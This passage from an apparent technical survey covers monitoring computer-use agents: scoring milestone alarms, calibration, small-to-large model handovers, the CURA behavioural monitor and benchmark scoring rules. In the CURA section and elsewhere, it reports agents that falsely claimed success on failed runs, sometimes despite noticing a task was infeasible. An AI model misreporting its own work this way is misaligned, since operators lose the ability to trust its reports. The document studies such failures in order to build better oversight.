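The OSWorld-Pro judge reads the run after it has finished, so it can use later steps that a live detector would not have seen. Suppose the agent clicks Save at step 20 and sees no confirmation, but reopens the file at step 45 and finds the change there. The judge can use step 45 to mark step 20 as a completion, while a live detector has to decide at step 20 or soon after. The judge's 94.3 is therefore evidence that it can produce useful reference labels, but it does not show how well a model would detect milestones during a run.

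A fair test would cut the record off at every step and ask the judge about that step alone. For a run of 55 steps, this takes about 28 times as many input tokens as reading the run once. It would probably also lower agreement with human labels. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a phone benchmark, a judge that assessed steps separately had a kappa of 0.51 to 0.61 with human annotators, lower than a judge that saw the whole run, mainly because it was more lenient.

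### Scoring alarms as events

A milestone happens at a single step, so the evaluator has to decide how close an alarm must be to count as a detection. For example, a run of 30 steps might have true milestones at steps 7, 14 and 22, while the detector raises alarms at steps 8, 14, 15 and 30.

If only exact matches count, the alarm at step 14 is right and the other three are wrong. Precision is 1/4, recall is 1/3 and F1 is 0.29. Exact matching is a strict way to score the alarm at step 8. The agent reached the milestone with its action at step 7, but the result first appeared on the next screenshot, so a careful detector could easily have waited for it.

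Allowing an error of one step fixes this, but the alarms at steps 14 and 15 now both match the same milestone. *Online Detection of Action Start in Untrimmed, Streaming Videos* (2018), which tests how quickly a program notices that an action has begun, counts only one detection per true event as correct. Under that rule, the alarms at steps 8 and 14 are correct, the one at 15 is a duplicate and the one at 30 is false. Precision is 2/4, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.57.

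| Rule | Alarms counted as right | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact step | 14 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0.29 |
| Within one step, one alarm per milestone | 8, 14 | 2/4 | 2/3 | 0.57 |
| Within one step, duplicates allowed | 8, 14, 15 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 0.71 |
| Within one step, each duplicate also raises recall | 8, 14, 15 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0.75 |

The last rule is the window-based F1 that Skat-Rørdam, Rasmussen and colleagues (2025) propose in *Evaluation of Stress Detection as Time Series Events*. It gives a recall of 75%, although the detector found only two of three milestones. They designed it for stress recorded by wearable sensors, where a person marks a long episode with a single button press. Several alarms near that press may all be reasonable, but an agent reaches a milestone only once, so there should be only one alarm. If each alarm earned a reward, the agent would be wrongly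 rewarded several times for the same milestone.

The size of the tolerance matters as much as the matching rule. *Statistical Evaluation of Anomaly Detectors for Sequences* (2020) warns that even a moderate tolerance can overstate performance, because it raises both precision and recall. In the example, 3 of the 30 steps are milestones but 9 are within one step of a milestone, so a one-step tolerance raises the chance that an alarm at a random step is close enough from 10% to 30%. With a tolerance of seven steps, the duplicate at step 15 would pass as an early detection of the milestone at step 22, and F1 would rise to 0.86.

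An early alarm is usually a worse mistake than a late one, because the agent has not yet reached the milestone. *Streaming Detection of Queried Event Start* (Eyzaguirre, Tang and colleagues, 2024) sets separate limits for early and late alarms in live video. For milestones, a sensible rule is to allow alarms to be one or two steps late, but no earlier than the disagreement between human annotators would explain. Researchers should fix these limits before they see the detector's results, and also report the exact-match score.

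### Delay, duplicates, order and calibration

An alarm one step late counts the same toward F1 as one on time, so a test should report delay separately. In the example, the matched alarms have delays of one step and zero, an average of half a step. This average leaves out the missed milestone at step 22, so it should be read alongside recall. A detector could have an average delay of zero by reporting only the most obvious milestones.

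Eyzaguirre and colleagues distinguish observation delay, which is how much of an event the detector must see before it can recognise it, from computation delay, which is how long the model takes to answer. For a computer-use agent, computation delay can be the longer of the two. In tests by Wei and colleagues, the small agent EvoCUA-8B takes about 2.6 seconds per reply, so it could take another three steps during a ten-second check.

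They also count only a detector's first few alarms for each event, so it can't succeed by raising alarms constantly. This works when the detector is looking for one named milestone. Otherwise it is simpler to report duplicates and false alarms as separate totals, because a duplicate makes an operator look at the same achievement twice, while a false alarm may lead the operator to believe that unfinished work is done.

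If a detector names the milestone it has found, the name must also be correct. Suppose the alarm at step 14 reports that the chart is on the slide when the agent has only added up the sales. The alarm comes at the right step but names the wrong milestone, so under one-to-one matching the F1 in the example would fall from 0.57 to 0.29. A test should also count how often the detector reports milestones in an order that the task rules out, such as the exported PDF before the chart it contains, and should penalise only those orders.

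The choice of threshold can greatly change a detector's results. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a monitor that predicts failures from an agent's sequence of actions. At a threshold of 0.957, it raised no false alarms but caught only 11.3% of failures. At 0.750, it caught 85.2% with a precision of 86.4%. The higher threshold might suit a system that resets the agent automatically, while the lower one might suit a system that alerts a person. A single F1 score doesn't show this tradeoff, so a test should report precision and recall across a range of thresholds.

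A test should also check calibration: of the steps that score around 0.9, about 90% should be milestones. A researcher sorts the steps into groups by score and compares each group's average score with its share of true milestones. A common summary is the expected calibration error,

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share of true milestones in group b − average score in group b|

where n_b is the number of steps in group b and N is the total. Because milestones are rare, most steps have scores near zero and can make this figure look excellent, so the groups above the alarm threshold need a separate check.

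The Milestone Monitor needs this check because class weighting during training inflates its scores. A researcher can correct such scores using labelled runs, which should be separate from the test runs.

### Designing a sound test

All runs of a task should be on the same side of the split between training and test data, to prevent the kind of leak that may affect the Milestone Monitor's results. Anything else fitted to data, including thresholds and calibration, needs the same separation. Wan and colleagues initially fitted the last component of their judge on the same benchmarks they used to test it. In a convincing check that any team can copy, they then repeated the test, scoring each run with a version that had not been fitted on it. The F1 on each of three benchmarks changed by less than two points.

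The test should include agents and applications that the detector has never seen. OSWorld-Pro covers 31 applications on 19 versions of Linux, so some applications can be held out. It is less useful for testing across agents because it has only one labelled run per task. Wang and colleagues later used their judge to score 14 models but report no human check of its labels on those runs. In *iOSWorld*, people also checked 32 runs from a second agent, which is a small sample but a good precaution.

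Testing on failed runs is essential because they contain nearly all the near misses, where the agent advances a subgoal but never completes it. In OSWorld-Pro, this happened with 8.4% of the subgoals, and the agent spent an average of 18.7 steps on each. Together, these steps make up about a quarter of the benchmark's total, and they are where a detector is most likely to report a milestone too soon.

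Ambiguous steps should stay in the test too. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits they were given, compared a judge with five human annotators on 100 runs. The judge cleared 17 of the 26 runs that most annotators considered acceptable (65%), and 10 of the 11 that all five considered acceptable (91%). Dropping the contested runs would have made the judge look far more reliable than it was. Wei and colleagues dropped contested steps from their test. A better approach is to publish every annotator's vote and report the score with and without the contested steps.

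Finally, the labels should come from people who have not seen the model's answer. After reading the verifier's reasoning, annotators in the study by Rosset and colleagues changed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether a run had succeeded, and their kappa with the verifier rose from 0.39 to 0.63. Nearly all the changes were from success to failure, often because the verifier had pointed out a real problem they had missed. The verifier's comments therefore helped correct labels, but testing it against the revised labels would overestimate its accuracy.

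Models can still reduce the labelling work. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), two language models labelled 150 failed runs. Two groups of people, who did not see the models' answers, then labelled all 74 runs on which the models disagreed and a random sample of 30 on which they agreed. Checking some of the agreed runs matters because two models can make the same mistake. The labelling scheme also had a category for runs with inconclusive evidence, so nobody had to guess.

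## Using milestones to watch an agent while it works

The operator of a live run mainly has to watch for stalls and silent drift. Wei and colleagues print a stalled run in which the agent has to add extra content for a game to a shopping cart, but spends three steps in a row trying to close the same dropdown menu. An agent that drifts in the sales task might filter the spreadsheet to the southern region, then add up, chart and paste the wrong figures without difficulty.

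Failed runs by the small agent EvoCUA-8B were 2.8 times as long as its successful ones, and those by Qwen3-VL-8B were 2.5 times as long. Failed runs also repeated actions more often. Some of the extra length is expected, because hard tasks take longer and an agent that doesn't stop on its own continues until the step limit. EvoCUA-8B solved 43.3% of OSWorld tasks and averaged 30.9 steps per task. If the ratio of 2.8 applies to those runs, a successful run took about 15 steps and a failed one about 43, so nearly four fifths of the agent's steps were in failed runs.

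The evidence for drift is less direct, because Wei and colleagues infer it from the failed runs in which the agent declared the task done. An agent can also wrongly declare a task done after a single missed click.

Having a large model check every step would cost too much. Kimi K2.5, one of the large models tested, cost an average of $0.132 per task over 22.4 steps, or about $0.006 per step. At that price, checking every step of an EvoCUA-8B run, which averages 30.9 steps, would cost about $0.18, more than having Kimi K2.5 do the whole task. A single check at the end would cost less than a cent, but by then an agent that went wrong has wasted its steps and may have, for example, sent the wrong chart to the board.

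### A small model with two alarms

The system that Wei and colleagues built lets a small model do the work and calls a large one when either of two text classifiers raises an alarm. It works as follows:

1. The small model takes a step, and both classifiers read the recent reasoning and actions.
2. If the Stuck Monitor's score reaches its threshold, the large model chooses the next action. It receives the small model's recent history, so it can continue from the current screen.
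3. If the Milestone Monitor's score reaches its threshold, a strong model checks the segment of the run since the last verified milestone. It sees the task, the reasoning and actions in that segment, and screenshots from the segment's start and end.
4. If the segment passes, the system saves the current screenshot as the start of the next segment and the small model continues.
5. If the segment fails, the large model takes over.

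The verifier has to check whether the segment advances the task and whether the screen matches what the user wanted. In the sales example, filtering to the southern region might look like progress, but it should fail the second check because it doesn't match the request.

Checking whole segments also limits the harm from a missed milestone. If the Milestone Monitor misses the filtering step but flags the finished chart, the verifier still receives the actions that led to the wrong region. But it doesn't receive the screenshots in between, so it may have to rely on the agent's account of them.

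### Success and cost

These are the results for the pair of models that Wei and colleagues compared most closely on each benchmark:

| Benchmark and system | Success | Cost per task | Steps by the large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld: EvoCUA-8B alone | 43.3% | $0.022 | 0% |
| OSWorld: Kimi K2.5 alone | 60.1% | $0.132 | 100% |
| OSWorld: both, with alarms | 58.2% | $0.051 | 40.5% |
| WebArena: AgentTrek-32B alone | 30.3% | $0.005 | 0% |
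| WebArena: GPT-5.2 alone | 60.1% | $0.335 | 100% |
| WebArena: both, with alarms | 58.8% | $0.208 | 56.3% |

On OSWorld, the combined system closed 89% of the gap between the two models at 39% of the large model's cost. Randomly splitting the tasks between the models at the same cost would solve only about 48% of them. The saving on WebArena was smaller (38%) because the system called the large model in 73% of the tasks, compared with 48% on OSWorld.

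The reported OSWorld cost of $0.051 per task is surprisingly low. The large model took about 10 steps per task, which alone would cost $0.060 at its usual price per step. Its steps must therefore have been cheaper than usual, perhaps because it received a shorter history. At the usual price, the system would cost at least $0.071 per task, reducing the saving from 61% to at most 46%.

Either alarm alone improved success on both benchmarks, and using both gave the best results. The small model gpt-oss-20b, which repeats itself less but drifts more, benefited more from milestone checks than from stall alarms. This supports the view that the alarms detect different problems, but it is not conclusive, because adding a second alarm also gives the large model more of the work, which could raise success even if the alarms were poorly timed.

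Wei and colleagues also compared their system with checks at fixed intervals of three, five and seven steps, and reported the best result. On OSWorld, the agent solved 55.1% of tasks at $0.07 each with fixed checks, and 58.2% at $0.05 with the two alarms. On WebArena, it solved 52.5% at $0.24 with fixed checks, and 58.8% at $0.21 with the alarms. The OSWorld difference is only about 11 tasks out of 359 and could be due to chance, but the WebArena difference is larger, at about 51 out of 812. WebArena runs last only about ten steps, so a fixed schedule can easily miss the right moment to check.

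*Cadence* (2026), a system for guiding coding agents, avoids fixed inspection intervals for a similar reason. The paper notes that a fixed schedule doesn't adjust to how the agent is doing, and that a serious error can become irreversible before the next inspection finishes.

However, the fixed-interval system had no Stuck Monitor, so its lower score could come from undetected stalls rather than badly timed checks. Testing milestone timing alone would require giving both systems the same Stuck Monitor and the same number of checks.

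An outside rerun was less favourable. Wang, Oh and colleagues, who developed the competing system LEASH, used the released monitors with EvoCUA-8B and the stronger Claude Opus 5 on 262 OSWorld tasks. The combination solved 58.4% of the tasks and called Opus 5 in 49.6% of them. EvoCUA-8B alone solved 42.4% and Opus 5 alone 72.9%, so the alarms closed only about 53% of the gap. Giving Opus 5 the same share of tasks at random should solve almost as many, about 57.5%. The random baseline that Wang, Oh and colleagues report solved more, 60.0%, while using Opus 5 in 45.4% of tasks, although a simple mix of the two agents would be expected to solve fewer than that.

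The rerun allowed only 50 actions per task, so a late handover to Opus 5 may have left it too few actions to recover. The thresholds may also have suited the original models better. Even so, an operator shouldn't assume the original savings will carry over to a new pair of models.

### What the design leaves unmeasured

Wei and colleagues report overall success but not what happens after a missed milestone. The Milestone Monitor's recall is about 65%. If misses were independent, it would flag the next milestone after a drift 65% of the time, and it would take about 1.5 milestones on average to flag one. A miss at the last milestone is worse because no later milestone can trigger a check.

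False alarms can also do more harm than wasting a check. Suppose the Milestone Monitor fires while the agent is halfway through drawing the chart. The verifier is instructed to answer only success or failure, so it may correctly find no finished chart, report failure, and hand a run that was going well to the large model. A third answer, "not yet", would avoid this. Wu and colleagues include one in StructAgent, where a check on the current subgoal can return "continue" if the agent has made useful progress but hasn't finished.

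The published results also don't separate the verifier's mistakes from the detector's. To improve the system, a developer would need to know how many drifting segments the detector sent to the verifier, how many of those the verifier rejected, and how many the large model then corrected.

### Watching behaviour instead

CURA, which Kumar and colleagues released in August 2026, monitors for general signs of trouble rather than milestones. They tested it on a strong agent that fully solved 290 of 361 OSWorld tasks. The agent ended 64 of its 71 failed runs by claiming success, and in 61 of those it mentioned no obstacle. It never used its tool for declaring failure.

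The agent's instructions partly explain this. They reserved that tool for unrecoverable errors and told the agent not to question an earlier model's judgement that the task was feasible. That model wrongly judged seven infeasible tasks to be feasible, and in four of them the agent recognised the problem in its reasoning but deferred to the earlier judgement. A weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, declared failure 142 times, but only 45% of its success claims were correct.

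CURA takes six measurements at each step:

- how often the agent has recently used phrases such as "different approach" or "going in circles";
- how unusual the step's duration, screen change and amount of text are compared with successful runs;
- how much the next screen differs from what a model trained on successful runs would predict;
- how many tokens the agent produces;
- how its visits are spread across different screens;
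- how new the current screen is.

It converts each measurement to a number of standard deviations from normal and adds them up, with signs chosen so that a higher total S_t means more risk. It then keeps a running sum,

W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + S_t − 0.5), with W₀ = 0

and raises an alarm when W_t reaches a threshold. This method, known as CUSUM, reacts to persistent trouble more than to a single odd step. A step with S_t = 3 adds 2.5 to the sum, and five normal steps with S_t = 0 cancel it. Seven such risky steps in a row bring the sum to 17.5, just above the 16.97 threshold that Kumar and colleagues used for a 10% false-alarm limit.

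They chose this threshold using only successful runs. The method guarantees, with 95% confidence, that at most 10% of successful runs will set off the alarm. This guarantee doesn't cover failed runs, so it would hold even if the alarm never detected one. It also depends on future successful runs resembling those used to set the threshold. When Kumar and colleagues switched to a stronger planning model, the false-alarm rate tripled, so an operator has to recalibrate after such a change.

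At the 10% limit, CURA caught 42.3% of failures, a median of 31 steps before the end of the run. It also raised an alarm in 6.6% of successful runs. That is about 30 failed runs and 19 successful ones, so roughly three in five alarms were in runs that failed.

Run length accounts for much of this result. When Kumar and colleagues ranked finished runs by risk, a combined score based on the agent's behaviour reached 0.828, where guessing would give 0.5. Ranking by the agent's output token count gave 0.802, and the difference was not statistically significant. CURA was more useful during a run. At the 10% limit, it caught 41% of failures in tests on new runs, compared with 34% for either a running sum of tokens or an alarm at step 40. That gap is about five failures, so a step limit is a reasonable starting point for an operator who has no monitor.

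A monitor can also look accurate just by recognising difficult tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) therefore compares successful and failed runs of the same task by the same model. Kumar and colleagues had only one original run per task, so they could not make this comparison.

The web monitor by Pan and colleagues had similar limits. When they allowed it to stop at most 10% of successful runs, it caught 32% of failures. They counted a catch only if it came at or after the first serious error that the agent never corrected. When they trained the monitor with every step of a failed run labelled as failing, it stopped about 90% of successful runs at its standard threshold. Labelling only the steps from that first error onwards reduced this to about 28%. The early steps of a failed run are often good, so a monitor trained to flag them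 will also interrupt successful runs.

### What each kind of signal misses

CURA caught 61% of failures in tasks that involved several applications, where agents tended to struggle for a long time. It caught 22% of browser failures and none of the five failures in the document editor and media player. In most of the failures it missed, the agent finished quickly, repeated little and confidently claimed success. A milestone check is more likely to catch these failures because it examines the result.

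Behaviour is more informative when the agent struggles without claiming any progress, which leaves a milestone detector with nothing to flag. But behaviour alone can't always distinguish a loop from legitimate repetition. Kumar and colleagues tried a rule that flagged repeated sequences of actions, and its results matched manual review on 12 of 15 long runs. It wrongly flagged an agent formatting table cells one at a time, and missed agents that kept switching between wrong approaches. They concluded that a practical loop detector needs a measure of progress, such as a milestone or a change in a file.

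The two approaches therefore complement each other, although Kumar and colleagues did not test them together. Neither reliably catches a bad plan, such as the one with the wrong style in the document-editing task. Milestones based on that plan would also be wrong, and the agent's behaviour looked normal.

### Choosing which milestones to check

An operator should always check the agent's final claim of success. In Kumar and colleagues' runs, 88% of claims made within ten steps were correct, compared with 41% of those made after more than fifty steps. Checking all 331 claims would have covered 64 of the 71 failures, more than twice as many as CURA's alarm caught. However, these checks would have come too late to save any steps.

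Earlier checks are most valuable where a lot of later work depends on the result. In the sales task, the filter is worth checking early because the totals, chart and slide all depend on it. The slide's title can wait for the final check, since a mistake there is quick to fix.

Payments, deletions and messages need a check before the agent acts. A milestone detector would only detect them afterwards, so the harness should pause the agent whenever it proposes one of these actions, regardless of the detector's score.

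Sometimes the verifier can't get the evidence it needs. If no check is available, the phone agent in *Coati* (2026) ends the task with the status "unverified" instead of reporting success, so the operator knows to look at the result.

### Setting the threshold

The best threshold depends on the cost of a check and the cost of a missed drift. In an example with invented numbers, an operator has 100 runs with five milestones each, and 20 of the runs drift once. Each drift is visible at one milestone, and the verifier recognises it 80% of the time if the detector flags that milestone. Each check costs $0.02, including the occasional unnecessary handover. The example ignores the chance that a later check catches the drift.

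| Threshold | Recall | Precision | Checks | Drifts missed | Total cost at $1 per miss | At $2 | At $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | – | – | 0 | 20.0 | $20 | $40 | $200 |
| High | 40% | 80% | 250 | 13.6 | $19 | $32 | $141 |
| Medium | 65% | 60% | 542 | 9.6 | $20 | $30 | $107 |
| Low | 90% | 30% | 1,500 | 5.6 | $36 | $41 | $86 |

If a missed drift costs $1, the checks barely cover their cost. At $2 per miss the medium threshold is cheapest, and at $10 the low one is. Moving from medium to low adds 958 checks, which cost about $19, and catches four more drifts, so it is worthwhile only if a missed drift costs more than about $4.80.

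An operator can make the same table from labelled runs of their own agent, using the precision and recall measured at several thresholds. The loss assigned to a miss should include time spent repairing damage as well as wasted computation. It will often be much larger for a task that changes shared files than for one that only looks up information.

### Responding to a failed check

A correct alarm can still make matters worse if the response to it is poor. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that separated failing runs from sound ones very well, scoring 0.94 on the same scale as CURA's 0.828. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On a set of question-answering tasks, these interventions cut the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64% to about 38%.

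They explain this with a simple formula. Let p be the agent's failure rate without intervention, r the share of failures that intervention rescues, and d the share of successes that it ruins. The change in the success rate is

p × r − (1 − p) × d

which is positive only when p > d / (r + d). In a pilot on simulated household tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so intervention could help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. It failed 89% of the time, and intervention did improve its results slightly.

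Handing the run to a stronger model can give much better values of r and d. Kumar and colleagues had CURA call a stronger model, which could correct the agent or make it plan again. When they reran 70 failed tasks this way, 23 succeeded. They also reran the 46 successful tasks on which CURA had raised a false alarm, and eight failed. That gives r ≈ 33% and d ≈ 3%, so intervention is worthwhile above a failure rate of about 8%, and their agent's failure rate was 20%.

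Some of those rescues would have happened anyway, because a second attempt can succeed by luck. Kumar and colleagues estimate that such variation could account for 13 of them. If only ten of the rescues were real, the break-even failure rate would rise to about 16%. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), a study of coding agents, recommends judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure, and comparing actions at equal numbers of attempts.

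Vasudev and colleagues suggest running about 50 tasks with and without intervention before using intervention widely. They also advise against intervening in the first two steps, when nearly all of the harm from their monitor occurred. Running a task twice and choosing the better result had more potential than interrupting the agent, but this is only safe if the first attempt has no lasting effects, such as a sent email.

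If the verifier returns "not yet", the agent should continue and the system should check again a few steps later. If the work is wrong, the large model should take over with the verifier's explanation and a record of the last verified milestone. Stopping the run instead is usually worse. In Kumar and colleagues' data, stopping at every alarm would have cut token use by 28% but reduced the share of solved tasks from 80.3% to 72.3%.

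In LEASH, the small model also follows the large model's work and assesses it every three steps. If the small model's internal activity suggests trouble, LEASH makes the large model reconsider its next action with more reasoning. On the 31 tasks where this happened, the system solved 64.5%, compared with 48.4% without the extra oversight. The difference is only about five tasks, so the evidence is encouraging but weak.

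A person should take over when the next step needs permission or information that neither model has. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* describes agents that fail to recognise that they can't pass a CAPTCHA or other human-verification page with ordinary clicks. Calling a larger model at such a page only adds cost. It also makes sense to call a person if the large model fails the same milestone twice, or if the request is ambiguous and a wrong guess would be hard to undo.

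### Long silences

If the detector reports no milestones for a long time, the agent may be stalled, drifting, or doing slow but legitimate work. The detector may also have missed a milestone. With a recall of 65%, it would miss three in a row about 4% of the time if the misses were independent.

*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) limits how long a coding agent may stay in one phase of its work, and also checks for repeated actions. An operator can similarly limit how long an agent may go between milestones. A sensible way to start is to measure the longest gap in each of a set of successful runs and choose a limit that only about 5% of those runs would exceed. For tasks like those in OSWorld-Pro, where a completed subgoal took about six steps on average, a limit of about 20 steps would be reasonable until the operator has better data.

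When the agent reaches the limit, the system should check the current state before deciding whether to hand over to the large model. If the verifier finds a milestone that the detector missed, the system can record it and restart the count. If the verifier finds steady progress on a long subgoal, such as formatting hundreds of cells, the system can allow more time. If it finds neither, the large model should take over, even when the agent's own account sounds confident.

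## Scoring agents by the milestones they reach

Benchmarks use several rules to convert the milestones an agent reaches into a score, and the choice of rule can change which agent ranks highest.

### One run under four rules

In another invented run of the sales task, the agent completes the first seven subgoals, forgets to correct the slide's title, exports the presentation as a PDF and puts the PDF in the shared folder. It then deletes the PDF by mistake while tidying the folder.

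Suppose the benchmark's script has five checkpoints of equal weight: slide 4 contains a bar chart, the chart shows the northern region's monthly totals, the title is correct, the shared folder contains a PDF, and that PDF shows the finished slide. Only the first two are met when the run ends.

| Rule | What it rewards | Score for this run |
|---|---|---|
| Share of checkpoints met in the final state | Results that last until the end, by any route | 2 of 5, or 40% |
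| Share of subgoals completed along the way | Everything the agent achieved, even if it later undid it | 9 of 10, or 90% |
| Furthest point in an unbroken chain | Getting far without skipping anything | 7 of 10, or 70% |
| All-or-nothing over subgoals | Completing every subgoal | 0% |

The user has no PDF, so 90% describes the result poorly, although it describes the agent's skills fairly. The chain rule gives no credit for the export because the title came before it on the list. That is harsh, since the export worked.

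All-or-nothing scoring penalises any gap but can leave damage unpenalised. Wang and colleagues, for example, count a subgoal as completed if any step completed it. If the agent had corrected the title but still deleted the PDF, it could score 100% under such a rule and 60% or less on the final state.

The score also depends on how the checkpoints are weighted. If the PDF's presence in the folder were worth 60% and the other four checkpoints 10% each, the final-state score would drop from 40% to 20%. No weighting is neutral, so the evaluator has to decide how much each part of the work is worth to the user.

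### OSWorld 2.0

*OSWorld 2.0* is the best-known benchmark that scores the final state in this way. It has 108 tasks, with an average of 27.25 checkpoints each, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent must submit an expense claim, which involves following a tutorial, finding the right amount among several on a receipt, checking the bank's records and taking account of an email that arrives while it is working.

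The script compares the machine's final state with all the checkpoints, in no fixed order, so any route to the right result counts. Most checks are ordinary code. Language models judge the rest, such as whether an email suits its context. Their judgements make up 11.53% of the total score and at most half of the score on any one task. In a September 2026 talk about *OSWorld 2.0*, its lead author, Mengqi Yuan, said that checkpoints are weighted by importance and difficulty. Filling in a name might earn a little credit, while finding the figure that the whole task depends on earns much more.

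The benchmark reports a binary score, which is the share of tasks on which the agent meets every checkpoint, and a partial score, which is the average share of credit earned per task. These were the results in June 2026 with a limit of 500 steps. "Batched" agents could take several actions per step. The last column is calculated from the other two scores.

| Agent | Binary | Partial | Cost per task | Partial score on tasks it did not complete |
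|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, batched | 18.2% | 48.9% | $34 | 38% |
| GPT-5.5, batched | 13.0% | 49.5% | $26 | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22 | 36% |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2 | 19% |

GPT-5.5 has a slightly higher partial score than Opus 4.7 but a much lower binary score, because it completes fewer tasks.

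A partial score can't be converted into a completion rate. If each task had 27 checkpoints and an agent met each one independently, it would have to meet about 94% of them to complete 20.6% of its tasks. Opus 4.8 completed that many with a partial score of 54.8%, because its failures are concentrated in certain tasks. This concentration is plausible, since one wrong figure early in an expense claim can make the agent miss several later checkpoints.

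Allowing more steps mostly raises partial credit rather than the number of tasks completed. On the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard kept by Snorkel AI, a company that supported the benchmark, the partial score of Opus 4.7 (without batching) rose from 39.8% to 49.1% when the limit went up from 300 to 500 steps. Its binary score rose from 13.0% to 13.9%, which is one extra task.

Completion rates fall steeply on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. None of the agents in the comparison completed any of the tasks that take more than 163 minutes, although their partial scores stayed well above zero.

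### Scores since June

Agents have improved a lot since then, but the newer figures come from different sources and are hard to compare. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) noted on 3 September that the official leaderboard had not changed since 25 June. Companies have published their own results, and Steel.dev, a site that collects them, records the metric and benchmark version used for each. The table combines Steel.dev's entries with those on Snorkel's leaderboard, both as of around the start of December 2026.

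| Agent | Partial | Binary | Source and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic, August release with modified tasks and grading |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum effort | 77.7% | 44.3% | Snorkel's leaderboard |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum effort, second entry | 68.3% | 31.4% | Snorkel's leaderboard |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% | Simular, which helped develop the benchmark |
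| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | – | OpenAI, offline subset of the August release |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 69.6% | 39.3% | Snorkel's leaderboard |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2% | – | Google, offline subset of the August release, best of three runs |

GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% is a partial score, so the right comparison is with the partial score of 54.8%, not the binary score of 20.6% from June. Even the comparison between partial scores is inexact, because the August release changed both the tasks and the grading.

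The two Opus 5 entries have the same effort and tool settings but differ by 9 points on the partial score and 13 on the binary one. Snorkel does not explain the difference, which could come from a change of release. The leading binary figure, 44.33%, doesn't correspond to a whole number of the 108 tasks. It would match 43 out of 97, so the entry may leave some tasks out or average several runs. Differences of a few points between companies' results are therefore weak evidence of which model is better. The improvement since June is clearer, because even the lower Opus 5 entry is well ahead of Opus 4.8 on both metrics.

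Epoch AI, a research organisation, charts the benchmark's binary score, while Steel.dev ranks agents by the partial score because it separates them better. The choice of score affects the ranking. On Snorkel's leaderboard, the entry with the second-highest partial score (73.1%) is fourth on the binary score.

### More subgoals but fewer finished tasks

OSWorld-Pro, Wang and colleagues' benchmark of dependent subgoals, gives agents credit for what a language model judges they achieved during the run. The scores exclude infeasible subgoals.

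| Agent | Tasks with all subgoals completed | Single subgoals completed | Steps per completed subgoal | Steps per failed subgoal | Steps per infeasible subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 86.7% | 6.7 | 12.1 | 12.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.4% | 89.2% | 9.9 | 28.7 | 39.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 85.6% | 7.2 | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 74.8% | 93.1% | 4.9 | 8.2 | 17.8 |
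| GPT-5.6-Luna | 74.4% | 93.2% | 5.6 | 10.7 | 26.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 55.1% | 78.2% | 7.3 | 19.9 | 22.5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 28.9% | 52.5% | 21.2 | 64.3 | 80.7 |

Opus 4.8 finishes the most tasks, but GPT-5.6-Luna completes more subgoals because it misses fewer of them in each task it fails. Tasks have about nine subgoals each, and in a failed task Luna misses roughly 2.4, while Opus 4.8 misses about 5.5. A user who can finish the last part by hand may find Luna more useful. Someone who needs the whole job done might prefer Opus 4.8, though its 3.3-point lead is about ten tasks out of 305 and could be due to chance.

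All-or-nothing scores are also more sensitive to the judge's mistakes. The judge agrees with people on 94.1% of subgoals, so if its errors were independent, it would get all nine subgoals of a task right only about 57% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because errors probably cluster in the runs that are hard to judge. Still, these errors are another reason not to read much into small gaps at the top of the table.

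The step counts add information that neither score contains. Opus 5 gives up on an infeasible subgoal after 9.5 steps on average, and Sonnet 5 after 39.8. A low count is good on infeasible subgoals but ambiguous on feasible ones that the agent failed, because it might have succeeded with a few more steps. An agent can also get a perfect score inefficiently. In one task, Opus 5 completed every subgoal but spent 59 consecutive steps on actions unrelated to the goal. Cost varies even more than step counts. Sol and Luna have nearly the same scores, but Sol costs $9.56 per task and Luna $0.51.

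Wang and colleagues also measured how often each kind of action advanced a subgoal. Clicks did so 92.5% of the time for Opus 4.8 but only 39.0% for MiniMax M3, which often missed the intended button. MiniMax M3's score of 75.2% on the original OSWorld gives little sign of this basic weakness. Because the judge is weak at assessing progress, developers should rely only on large gaps like this one.

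### Phone tasks and whole projects

*AndroidLens* applies the same idea to phones, with 571 tasks in Chinese and English that take a person about 26 steps on average. Each task contains nested sub-targets. Annotators divided each task into subtasks that can be checked separately, carried them out on a phone, and recorded the final page of each subtask, with its key elements, as a milestone.

The judge reads a run ten actions at a time, looking for one milestone after another. When milestones can come in any order, such as filtering products by price and by brand, the judge receives the whole group at once and reports which ones the agent has completed and at which step.

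A run succeeds if the agent reaches every milestone. Average task progress is

ATP = (1/N) × Σ (milestones reached in task i / milestones in task i)

where N is the number of tasks. A third measure divides the agent's steps by the steps a person needed to reach the same milestone.

The developers tested eight agents on real phones, using 110 of the tasks and a limit of 50 steps. The best, Mobile-Agent-E, completed 12.73% of tasks, averaged 50.47% progress, and took 1.18 times as many steps as a person. Qwen2.5-VL-7B completed no tasks but made 29.89% progress. These agents date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how current agents perform.

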